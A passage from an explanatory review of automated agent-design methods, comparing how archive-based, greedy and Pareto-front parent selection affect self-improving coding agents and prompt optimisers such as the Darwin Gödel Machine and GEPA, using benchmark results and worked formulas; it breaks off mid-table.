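Cumulative searches produced many weak agents. In graduate science, their fifteen best averaged only 20.7% on the training questions, compared with 29.1% for parallel curation and 28.8% for evolutionary curation. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Some of those cumulative agents were probably crashing or returning answers in an unusable form. Their scores also had a spread of 13.2 points between runs, which would fit one bad run out of three.

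Weak agents in the archive might lead the meta-agent to write more weak agents, because it reads all of them under cumulative curation. The length of the text could also be a problem, since a cumulative meta-agent reads 645 agent descriptions in total over 30 rounds, compared with 210 under either of the other rules. El and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

*Weak-for-Strong* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found something similar. On MGSM, the best agent from a full search with Hu and colleagues' method, which uses a growing archive, roughly matched but did not beat the best of 30 independent samples written in the first round. This is only partly independent support, because James Zou is an author of both *Weak-for-Strong* and El and colleagues' paper, and MGSM is also the benchmark on which El and colleagues found their largest effect.

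### Later tests with stronger models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, and a more capable meta-agent might make better use of its earlier designs. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the three-way comparison with newer models, but several 2026 experiments provide relevant evidence.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran the closest experiment to Stanford's in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They designed agents for AIME, a school mathematics competition, with GPT-4.1-nano answering the questions. One method drew 50 independent designs, and another used ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system that chooses which earlier programs to build on. They then evaluated each method's chosen agent ten more times. ShinkaEvolve's agent had a 0.49 probability of beating the independently sampled one in a given run. The two methods used different mixes of models to write the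 agents, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of context curation, but its result agrees with the near-tie at Stanford.

Using a stronger meta-agent with the cumulative rule did not help either. Results got worse when Gideoni and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro in Hu and colleagues' system. The new meta-agent often wrote agents that failed because they tried to draw plots or to run code written by the answering model. This was a side observation in an appendix and may reflect a poor fit between the prompts and the model.

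They also tried something close to the missing fourth rule, though on finding mathematical bounds instead of designing agents. The designer saw three programs drawn at random from those in the previous batch that had run without error, regardless of their scores. This matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems, compared with four for independent sampling. Seeing earlier programs may therefore help a little even when they aren't chosen by score.

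The strongest evidence for a full history comes from *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026). The meta-agent, Claude Opus 4.6 working as a coding agent, designed text-classification agents that called GPT-OSS-120B. It could search files holding the code, scores and execution traces of every earlier agent, instead of receiving the archive in one long prompt. An execution trace is a step-by-step record of a run, including the prompts, the model's outputs and any tool calls. Lee and colleagues then varied what the files contained. The accuracies below are on the questions used during the search.

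| What the meta-agent could read | Median agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point only (independent samples) | 34.0% | 44.2% |
| Code and scores of earlier agents | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and execution traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The second row is close to cumulative curation, where the meta-agent also sees code and scores. Even with a much stronger meta-agent that could choose what to read, this history gave no clear gain over independent sampling. Results improved when the meta-agent could see how earlier agents had failed. In the earlier invented example, the meta-agent could tell from Coder's score of 40% that it is weak, but it would need a trace to see that Coder's programs crash, which points directly to the repair loop that turns Coder into Debugger.

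This makes it less likely that the amount of history was the main problem at Stanford. Lee and colleagues found that in their most demanding setting, the meta-agent read a median of 82 files per round and consulted more than 20 earlier agents. They did not test a version that kept the traces of only the best few agents, so we can't tell from the table how much of the archive the meta-agent needed.

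*EMHO* (2026), a study of agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, comes closer to separating the two. In one condition, the meta-agent kept its traces but lost its record of earlier revisions and their scores. The score on a navigation task fell from the full system's level to 66.7. Removing only the traces also lowered the score. Both kinds of information therefore seem useful, but this was one task, scored on the same set that guided the search.

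### When a designed agent pays for itself

El and colleagues also asked whether the better agents were worth the money. Suppose a search costs C₀, and the agent it finds costs c per question and answers a share a of the questions correctly. After n questions,

cost per correct answer = (C₀ + n × c) / (n × a).

A hand-written agent has no search cost, so its cost per correct answer is simply its price per question divided by its accuracy. Write c_d and a_d for the designed agent and c_h and a_h for the hand-written one. Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even point:

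n = C₀ / (c_h × a_d / a_h − c_d).

As an invented example, suppose both agents cost one cent per question, but the designed one solves 66% of the questions and the hand-written one 60%. At the hand-written agent's cost per correct answer, the designed agent's results would cost 1.1 cents per question. The designed agent therefore saves a tenth of a cent per question, and a $15 search pays for itself after 15,000 questions. If the designed agent cost 1.1 cents or more per question, the search would never pay for itself.

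With parallel curation, the designed agents broke even at about 15,000 questions in both reading comprehension and general knowledge. They never broke even in any other combination of benchmark and curation rule, including in mathematics, where the accuracy gains were largest. The evolutionary agent solved 1.39 times as many test questions as the hand-written one, so on those averages it must have cost at least 39% more to run.

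Agents designed under cumulative curation cost the most per question, followed by the evolutionary and then the parallel ones. The hand-written agents cost the least. Writing new agents was also most expensive under cumulative curation, where the cost of each one rose steadily as the prompt grew. Under the other rules, it stayed roughly flat.

Cost per correct answer is a narrow measure of value. El and colleagues say it is best suited to tasks where a user can reliably check answers and discard the wrong ones. Someone who needs 54% accuracy and cannot check the answers may be willing to pay more per correct answer to get it.

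Newer models have not clearly made automatic design more cost-effective. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six automatic design systems, including that of Hu and colleagues, with models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the cost of the search included, the automatic designs often cost about ten times as much as a five-way majority vote and performed little or no better. The exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions, on which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited substantially from the more elaborate designs.

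### Whether the agents became more alike

El and colleagues averaged each agent's cosine similarity to the others on the training questions and plotted the averages as histograms. Evolutionary agents were generally the most similar to one another, followed closely by parallel agents, and cumulative agents were the least similar.

The low similarity of the cumulative agents is weak evidence of useful diversity, because cosine similarity falls when accuracy falls. In mathematics, the fifteen best agents averaged 22.4% accuracy under cumulative curation and 42.7% under evolutionary curation. Independent agents with those accuracies would have similarities of about 0.22 and 0.43. El and colleagues left out agents that solved no questions, but an agent that solves only a few still has low similarity to most others.

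Accuracy matters less in the comparison between parallel and evolutionary curation. Their fifteen best agents averaged 39.8% and 42.7% respectively in mathematics, a difference that would by itself produce a similarity gap of only about 0.03. The observed gap was also small, so accuracy could still explain some of it. The best evidence for a real difference in diversity comes from graduate science, where the parallel agents were both slightly more accurate and more diverse.

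The paper's check with Hamming agreement showed similar trends, but it does not remove the problem. Any score above zero was first counted as a success. In graduate science, an agent had five tries at each question, so one that guessed at random would succeed at least once on 76% of the questions. At success rates that high, Hamming agreement has the same bias as cosine similarity.

The results for coverage are different. For each rule, El and colleagues pooled the 90 agents from its three runs and measured their coverage of the training questions.

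| Coverage by 90 agents | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 89.1% | 95.3% | 93.0% |
| Reading | 96.6% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| General knowledge | 99.2% | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| Graduate science | 91.9% | 94.4% | 91.9% |
| Average | 94.2% | 95.9% | 94.4% |

The cumulative agents looked the least similar, yet they had the lowest average coverage. They did not fail on different questions in a way that made up for one another's errors. Their last place depends on the mathematics result, since they had the highest coverage of the three in reading and tied for the highest in general knowledge.

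Parallel curation has the highest average, but the differences are small. In mathematics, the scores of 95.3% and 93.0% correspond to 122 and 119 correct answers out of 128. In general knowledge, evolutionary curation is ahead by two questions. The graduate science percentages match 151 and 147 out of 160, which suggests that each of the five attempts at a question was counted separately.

Pooling the three runs may also overstate the diversity a user would get from a single evolutionary search. Each search produces only 30 agents, and the three searches can develop in different directions. Under parallel curation, by contrast, no agent depends on an earlier one, so 90 agents from three runs are much like 90 from one long run. The paper also lacks a baseline of one agent run 90 times, so repeated tries and lucky guesses may account for some of the coverage.

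A more recent experiment suggests why choosing parents by average score might do little for coverage. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) used Lee and colleagues' system to improve an agent that predicts criminal charges from case descriptions. The agent's accuracy on a single try rose by 25 points, but its coverage over 64 tries rose by only 3. The new agent solved 49 of the 53 cases that the original had solved at least once, plus 7 others. Most of the improvement came from solving the same cases more reliably. In another search, on questions that require combining several documents, the agent with the highest accuracy on one try was not the one with the highest coverage over 128 tries.

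These are repeated tries by one agent, whereas El and colleagues pooled different agents. But the same pressure applies when a search ranks parents by average score. An agent that learns to reliably solve a question it used to solve only some of the time rises in the ranking as much as an agent that improves by the same amount on a question no other agent can solve.

### What top-seven selection leaves untested

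None of the three rules is quality-diversity search. Evolutionary curation chooses the seven highest scorers even if they are nearly identical. If seven small variants of Voter, the invented majority-vote agent, scored highest, the meta-agent would see nothing else. Cumulative curation keeps unusual agents, along with failures and near-copies, but it has no rule for choosing the best agent of each kind. The starting agent named "Quality-Diversity" has no influence on how the search selects parents.

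Parallel curation may come closest of the three to showing the meta-agent a diverse set. It leaves out the meta-agent's own designs, but in every round it presents seven hand-written agents that work in clearly different ways, from debate to majority voting. Evolutionary curation starts with the same seven and replaces them as higher scorers appear. The slight difference in diversity could come as much from losing those varied examples as from reusing successful designs.

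A fairer test of quality-diversity would still show the meta-agent seven earlier agents, but choose the best one from each of seven behavioural groups. If the resulting agents were as accurate on unseen questions as those from evolutionary curation, and their failures overlapped less, the trade-off would come from choosing by score alone. If they did worse, the trade-off would look more fundamental. The Stanford experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it tested only showing the meta-agent the best earlier agents, all of them, or none of them.

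## Archive or best-so-far: the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

In the Stanford experiment, the meta-agent saw seven earlier agents even under the most selective rule, so the experiment did not test greedy search. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, allows a more direct comparison. When it drew parents from a full archive, it scored 10.3 percentage points higher than its greedy version on one benchmark and 8.0 points higher on another.

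The archive's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain because each greedy score seems to come from a single search. Experiments from 2026 with stronger models give less support to archives. In one, a search close to greedy scored higher than two archive-based systems.

### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests on coding tasks.

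The search starts from one simple agent with two tools, which let it run shell commands and view or overwrite files. Each round then has four steps:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, about 50 more. The system archives every agent that can still edit code, however low its score, and discards the rest.

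In Hu and colleagues' system, one fixed meta-agent writes all the new agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent is also the meta-agent, so if the search picks a poor parent, it starts from a worse design and relies on an agent that is worse at programming to improve it. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at modifying itself.

Each search ran for 80 rounds on either SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, or Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench and o3-mini on Polyglot. Newer models score much higher on both benchmarks, so only the differences between search rules matter here.

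### How the system draws a parent

Let αᵢ be agent i's score, between 0 and 1, and nᵢ the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight in the draw is

wᵢ = sᵢ × hᵢ,

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (αᵢ − 0.5))),

hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ).

The chance of drawing agent i is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The factor s rises with the agent's score, and h falls as the agent has more children.

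Suppose the archive holds only two agents, one scoring 50% and the other 30%, and the weaker one has no children.

| Working children of the stronger agent | Its weight | Weight of the weaker agent | Chance of drawing the stronger agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 46% |

At first, the stronger agent is about four times as likely as the weaker one to be chosen as a parent. Once the stronger agent has had four working children, the weaker one becomes the more likely choice. Zhang and colleagues describe the selection probability as roughly proportional to score, but the formula is steeper than that. An agent scoring 20% has less than a tenth of the weight of an agent scoring 50% with the same number of children.

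The Darwin Gödel Machine paper calls h a novelty bonus, but h does not measure whether an agent is different. Ten near-copies of Voter, the invented majority-vote agent, would each get the full bonus until they had children. The Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore not a quality-diversity search in the strict sense. Comparing it with greedy search tests whether building on weaker and less-used agents helps, but not whether those agents need to behave differently.

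### What greedy search scored

Zhang and colleagues changed only how the system chose parents. In another version, they kept the archive but had the starting agent write every new agent.

| Search rule | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Draw from the archive (full system) | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the highest scorer (greedy search) | 39.7% | 30.0% |
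| Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Draw from the archive, but the starting agent writes every new agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The paper's main text compares the full system with the latest-agent rule, which trails it by 27 and 24 points on the two benchmarks. That comparison exaggerates the value of an archive. The latest-agent rule builds on the newest agent even when the last change made it worse, so it is not greedy search. Greedy search, which the paper reports in an appendix, is the fairer baseline. It achieved about two-thirds of the full system's improvement over the starting agent on both benchmarks.

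The latest-agent search also produced more broken agents than the full system. On SWE-bench, only 32.5% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. The rate was also 32.5% in the search where the starting agent wrote every new agent, so the agents in the latest-agent search apparently never got better at writing new ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report this figure for greedy search.

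### How far to trust the gap

The strongest agents were tested on 200 SWE-bench tasks, so the gap of 10.3 points is about 21 tasks. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the gap is about two standard errors. On Polyglot, which had only 50 test tasks, the full system solved 19 and greedy search solved 15. That gap is 8 points with a standard error of about 9, so luck in the testing alone could easily explain it.

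Repeating the whole search gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is consistent with runs that solved 19, 21 and 21 tasks. The greedy score is 10.7 points below that mean. If greedy searches vary about as much from run to run, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.06. A real advantage for the full system is therefore likely, although three runs are too few to estimate the variation well.

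The scores are also inflated because they come from the tasks that guided the search. The full system's best agent scored 38.0% on those tasks but 30.7% on all 225 Polyglot tasks. That drop of 7.3 points is almost as large as the gap between the two rules. The paper has no full-benchmark score for the greedy agent, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap would remain on new tasks.

Unequal costs also complicate the comparison. A run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the latest-agent search and the search with a fixed writer cost about $10,000 each. Better agents are given longer tests, so a more successful search costs more for the same number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues do not list the cost of the greedy search. If it also cost less, a fair comparison would have let it run for longer.

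### Two dips on the way to the best agent

The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent shows how an archive might help. Two agents in that line, created at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but the system built on them and eventually produced an agent better than all its predecessors. A greedy search would have gone back to the highest-scoring agent both times.

These two agents may have been genuine stepping stones, or they may have been as good as their parents and scored lower by chance. A score based on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, so small dips will often be noise. An archive is useful in either case, but if the dips were noise, a greedy search that retested promising agents might have done just as well.

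The improvements were fairly ordinary. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace specific text instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

They were still useful when Zhang and colleagues changed the model or the benchmark, though by very different amounts:

| Agent | Tested with | Starting agent | Best agent found |
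|---|---|---|---|
| From the SWE-bench search | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| From the SWE-bench search | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| From the SWE-bench search | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| From the Polyglot search | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| From the Polyglot search | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| From the Polyglot search | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

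The SWE-bench agent transferred well, but the Polyglot agent gained only about three tasks out of 225 with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues did not run the greedy agents in these tests, so the results provide little evidence about whether an archive leads to more general designs.

### The same comparison outside coding

The Darwin Gödel Machine proposes improvements through a fixed step whose instructions are specific to coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing an agent that solves tasks and a meta-agent that can rewrite the whole program, including itself. The system still draws parents from an archive according to their scores and how many children they have.

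Each search ran for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it writes the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements during training. The robot's goal was to walk forward during the search and to raise its body as high as possible in the final test.

The table gives the median of five runs on the final test, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

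| Search | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Archive, editable meta-agent | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Latest agent only, editable meta-agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Archive, fixed meta-agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

With five runs, a bootstrap interval for the median normally spans the lowest to the highest run. The intervals in the first two search rows do not overlap on either task, so every search with an archive apparently beat every search without one. This is much firmer evidence than a single run per rule would give.

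However, the comparison has the same weakness as the one from 2025, because the search without an archive always builds on the newest agent. *Hyperagents* has no greedy baseline in these experiments, so the results show only that a search needs some protection from its own bad changes, not that it needs a whole archive.

The 0.0 scores in paper review are also misleading. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format. If the test contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, an agent that fixed the format and then guessed would score about 0.5. Much of the gain from 0.0 to 0.710 may therefore come from one formatting fix, which most of the searches without an archive failed to make or keep.

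The system's results on Polyglot help check the earlier gap between archive and greedy search. Zhang and colleagues ran five archive searches with the same 50 search tasks and 80 rounds as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The median score was 34.0%, with an interval from 30.0% to 38.0%, so at least one search probably finished at 30.0%, the same score as the single greedy search in 2025. The two systems differ, so the comparison is rough, but it makes the greedy score look less unusual.

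### Judging a parent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* a mismatch between a coding agent's score and how much its descendants improve. The mismatch is a problem for the Darwin Gödel Machine as well as greedy search, since both favour high-scoring parents.

Their solution is to judge a potential parent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. If the agents in a clade have solved S tasks and failed F in total, the system draws a random number from the distribution

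Beta(κ(1 + S), κ(1 + F)).

This distribution is centred close to the clade's success rate and narrows as the number of tests grows. A larger κ makes the draws less random. The system draws one number for each agent and builds on the agent with the highest, a method called Thompson sampling. Draws vary more for clades with few tests, so the system sometimes selects their agents again.

Suppose the invented agents have each attempted 20 tasks. Voter solved 12 and its child Picker solved 11. Coder solved only 8, but its child Debugger solved 14, and Debugger's child solved 15.

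| Parent | Own score | Clade total | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 60% | 23 of 40 | 58% |
| Coder | 40% | 37 of 60 | 62% |

A rule based on the agents' own scores would select Voter over Coder, but with κ = 1, Coder would get the higher draw about two times in three. Debugger would be a stronger candidate than either, because its clade solved 29 of 40.

The clade score measures an agent's value as a stepping stone, but it only becomes informative once the agent has descendants. When Coder is new and has no children, its clade score reflects only its own 40%, so its first chance to produce a child depends on the randomness of the draw.

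The system also decides when to write a new agent and when to test an old one further. According to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, it writes a new one whenever

(number of tests so far)^α ≥ number of agents,

where α is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the scores above. With α = 0.6, for example, 100 tests would support about 16 agents. Otherwise it tests an existing agent on one more task, again choosing by Thompson sampling but using only that agent's own results. This spends little on agents that fail early, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives every working agent the same set of tests before it decides which deserve more.

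A theoretical argument also supports judging agents by their clades. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of every clade would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real search can only estimate these values from the few descendants it has produced so far.

### Whether a better choice of parent pays off

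If the clade score identifies better parents, it should eventually lead to better agents. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) compared the two systems in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, running three searches with each on the newer model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both systems started from 60.0% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, a difference of one task, and both had a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

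The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 16 hours instead of 43 with almost the same number of task evaluations. Ren and colleagues' group overlaps with the group that built it, but a difference of one task does not suggest much bias in its favour.

The small difference may partly reflect noisy measurements. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, point out that the Huxley-Gödel Machine tests agents on randomly chosen tasks, so an agent can score well because it happened to get easy ones. Their system, SIFT, tests all agents on the same tasks. It also has a language model compare the code of new agents with that of strong earlier ones, which helps guide the search before the slow tests finish. Ten such comparisons cost about 44 cents, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6.

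SIFT draws parents with a probability proportional to

exp(−α × r_b − β × r_a) / (1 + v)^η,

where r_b is the agent's rank in the code comparisons, r_a its rank by accuracy, and v the number of times the search has already used it as a parent. The settings α, β and η control the strength of each part. The bottom of the fraction is nearly the same as the Darwin Gödel Machine's bonus for having few children.

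SIFT started from the same Polyglot agent as the Darwin Gödel Machine and reached 35.1% on the full benchmark in 30 rounds, compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7% in 80 rounds. Three repeat SIFT searches scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. However, Fu and colleagues also had to replace the model that rewrites the agents, because the original model was no longer available. Their result shows that a search with far fewer rounds can work, but it does not isolate the effect of how SIFT chooses parents.

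### Keeping the parent rule and changing the evidence

The Mendel Gödel Machine chooses parents as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, but changes what an agent sees when it edits its code. Previous systems showed the agent the record of one failed task. Liu and colleagues also let it see its own records from two different tasks, or its record of one task beside another agent's record of the same task, where the other agent comes from a different branch of the archive.

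Comparing results across tasks and agents helps narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent fails a task that required it to search files, edit code and run tests. Any of the three could be at fault. If it also fails a task that required only searching and planning, the search tool becomes the most likely cause. If another agent solved the original task with the same search tool but a different editor, the editor becomes the more likely cause.

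Both systems had a budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 new agents, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the model.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| Without comparisons between tasks | – | 79.7% |
| Without comparisons between branches | – | 74.6% |

The SWE-bench difference is only three tasks out of 60. The Polyglot difference of 15.3 points is more convincing, and larger than the gap between archive and greedy search in 2025. The Mendel Gödel Machine also tests agents more often on tasks that others have failed, so the records may not account for the whole difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few repeat searches because of the cost.

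Still, the result agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that a meta-agent benefits from seeing how earlier agents failed. Without comparisons between branches, the score fell slightly below that of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which suggests another use for an archive. An agent unlikely to be chosen as a parent may still be worth keeping if it solved a task that the current parent failed, because its record shows how. Greedy search could also use such records if it stored them for the agents it rejected.

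### Archive against latest agent, with newer models

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) repeated, on a small scale, the comparison between an archive and the latest-agent rule. Both searches made ten revisions, scored each new agent on ten tasks, and returned the revision with the best score. The archive search alternated between choosing a parent at random and choosing the highest scorer.

*SelfSearch* also introduces a search that uses no task scores. It develops two lines of agents, and each line always builds on its latest version. Before an agent edits itself, it reads records of the previous editing sessions in both lines, including tool calls that failed. If it had trouble reading a long file, for example, it might build a better file viewer.

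Yang and colleagues tested the results on 110 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 60 from a version that covers other programming languages. Their percentages convert to the following numbers of solved tasks.

| Search | GPT-5.6 models, of 170 | DeepSeek-V4 models, of 170 | Total, of 340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 116 | 131 | 247 |
| Latest agent only | 121 | 134 | 255 |
| Archive | 118 | 137 | 255 |
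| No scores (average of the two lines) | 120 | 138 | 258 |

The archive and the latest-agent rule tied exactly, whereas in 2025 they had finished 27 points apart on SWE-bench. But the new experiment was much shorter, and none of its searches improved the starting agent much, so a difference had little room to appear. Scores from ten tasks are also very unreliable for choosing parents. The tie is weak evidence that archives are useless, but it shows that always building on the latest agent no longer necessarily leads to poor results.

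A likely reason is that newer models break their own code less often. In one of the searches by Ren and colleagues, 41 of 48 new agents passed basic checks that they could run, and six of the seven rejections were mistaken. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, about half of the new agents could no longer edit code.

### Choosing the best child, or choosing none

Ren and colleagues' own system, ELITE (unrelated to MAP-Elites), also works without task scores or an archive. In each round, it makes seven separate changes to the same parent. A language model then reads the seven resulting programs, selects changes that fit together, and writes one new agent that combines them. The new agent replaces its parent only if it passes checks that it runs properly.

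They also tried a version that scored the seven children on 30 tasks and kept the best one. This is close to greedy search, except that the new parent only has to beat its siblings. Another version made a single change per round and built on it directly, which is the latest-agent rule with checks for broken code. They ran all the searches on SWE-bench Pro and used the other two benchmarks to test whether the improvements carried over.

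| Search | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 3 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 3 |
| Best of seven children | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 1 |
| One change per round, no scores | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 1 |
| ELITE: combined changes, no scores | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 3 |
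| ELITE without the checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% | 3 |

Keeping the best of seven children gave the highest score on SWE-bench Pro, ahead of both archive systems. However, Ren and colleagues ran it only once, and it could have used up to 2,100 task evaluations if it ran for the usual ten rounds, compared with about 800 for each archive system. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that a search needs an archive to make progress, but it does not show that greedy search is better. Making seven attempts from the same parent may provide some of the protection an archive does, since one bad change no longer decides what comes next.

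In the row without checks, where nothing filtered out broken code, the final agent scored slightly below the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro and well below it on the other benchmarks. With the checks in place, even the search that made one unscored change at a time gained more than 20 points on SWE-bench Pro. Much of the archive's benefit to the Darwin Gödel Machine may have come from letting the search recover from damaged agents, and a simple test can serve that purpose with less computation.

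The archives also did not prevent overfitting to the search benchmark. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines gained more than 26 points on SWE-bench Pro, but their agents were hardly better than the starting agent on the two transfer benchmarks, where ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 points. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again did best on both transfer benchmarks, although the archive systems had only one run each. Both archive systems keep agents with low scores, but they use scores from a single benchmark to decide which agents to build on.

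## Keeping the best prompt for each task: GEPA against greedy selection

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors choose parents mainly by overall score, so an agent gets no extra credit for solving a question that every other agent fails. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) keeps candidates that have the best score so far on at least one question, even if their average is low, and can use any of them as a parent.

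*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with greedy selection while keeping the rest of the search the same. It gained 12.44 points over the starting prompts, about twice as much as greedy selection. In a 2026 comparison that also changed only the rule for choosing parents, its lead over greedy selection was much smaller. The advantage is probably real in the original setting, but there is little evidence that it holds generally.

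### How GEPA revises a prompt

GEPA changes only an agent's prompts. The model and the code that connects the model calls stay fixed. The search draws on training questions for examples of failure and on validation questions for scores. Each round has five steps:

1. Choose a parent with the selection rule.
2. Run it on three training questions, recording the model's reasoning, any tool outputs and the scorer's comments.
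3. Show this record to a language model, which rewrites one of the parent's prompts.
4. Run the new candidate on the same three questions, and discard it unless it scores higher than its parent.
5. Run it on all the validation questions and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

The scorer's comments can be specific. In one question-answering task, they list the documents the agent still needed to find. Step 4 takes little compute, but it is a weak filter. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *AdaGEPA* that a candidate can pass it and still do worse than its parent on the full validation set.

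Step 5 uses most of the budget. HotpotQA's questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and its validation set has 300 of them. The whole search made 6,871 test runs, enough to test about 22 candidates on all 300 questions.

### Choosing a parent from three prompts

Suppose the pool holds three prompts and the validation set has four questions. *Stepwise* tells the model to reason step by step, *Short* is a shorter version of *Stepwise*, and *Units* tells the model to convert all units before calculating.

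| Prompt | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Short | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

GEPA chooses a parent as follows:

1. Record the best score on each question. Here it is 1 on all four.
2. List the prompts that reach the best score on each question: Stepwise and Short on Q1 and Q2, Stepwise on Q3, and Units on Q4.
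3. Remove dominated prompts. One prompt dominates another if it does at least as well on every question and better on at least one. Stepwise dominates Short, so Short drops out.
4. Draw a parent with a probability proportional to the number of questions it leads. Stepwise leads three and Units leads one, so their chances are 75% and 25%.

The prompts that remain after step 3 make up the Pareto front. Greedy selection would build on Stepwise every time. Top-k selection with k = 2 would add Short, which solves no question that Stepwise doesn't. Only GEPA's rule could select Units, and a revision that added step-by-step reasoning to it might solve all four questions.

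The rule resembles MAP-Elites with one cell per question, except that every prompt competes in every cell.

It becomes much less selective on a long test. When scores are only 0 or 1, every prompt that solves a question ties for the lead on it, and domination becomes rare. If two prompts each solve half the questions independently, the chance that the first does at least as well as the second on all n questions is

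0.75ⁿ.

This probability is 32% for four questions, 0.3% for twenty, and practically zero for 300. Nearly every prompt then stays on the front, and its chance of becoming a parent depends on how many questions it solves. A prompt that solves 60% of the questions is at most 1.2 times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 50%. Selection is then close to weighted sampling from the whole archive, and a prompt gets no extra weight for solving a question that no other prompt solves. *Mara Chain* (2026) identifies the same problem and addresses it by capping the number of prompts on the front.

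A larger validation set also leaves fewer candidates to choose from. *RoboPhD* (2026) reports that, with a budget of 1,500 test runs, GEPA explored about 7 candidates when it used 200 validation questions and about 13 when it used 100. Test scores were higher with the smaller set in all eight paired comparisons.

### Changing only the selection rule

Agrawal and colleagues tested greedy selection, GEPA's own selection rule, and beam search (here, top-k selection with k = 4) with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. The table gives scores on unseen test questions.

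| Task | Starting prompts | Greedy | Beam search | GEPA |
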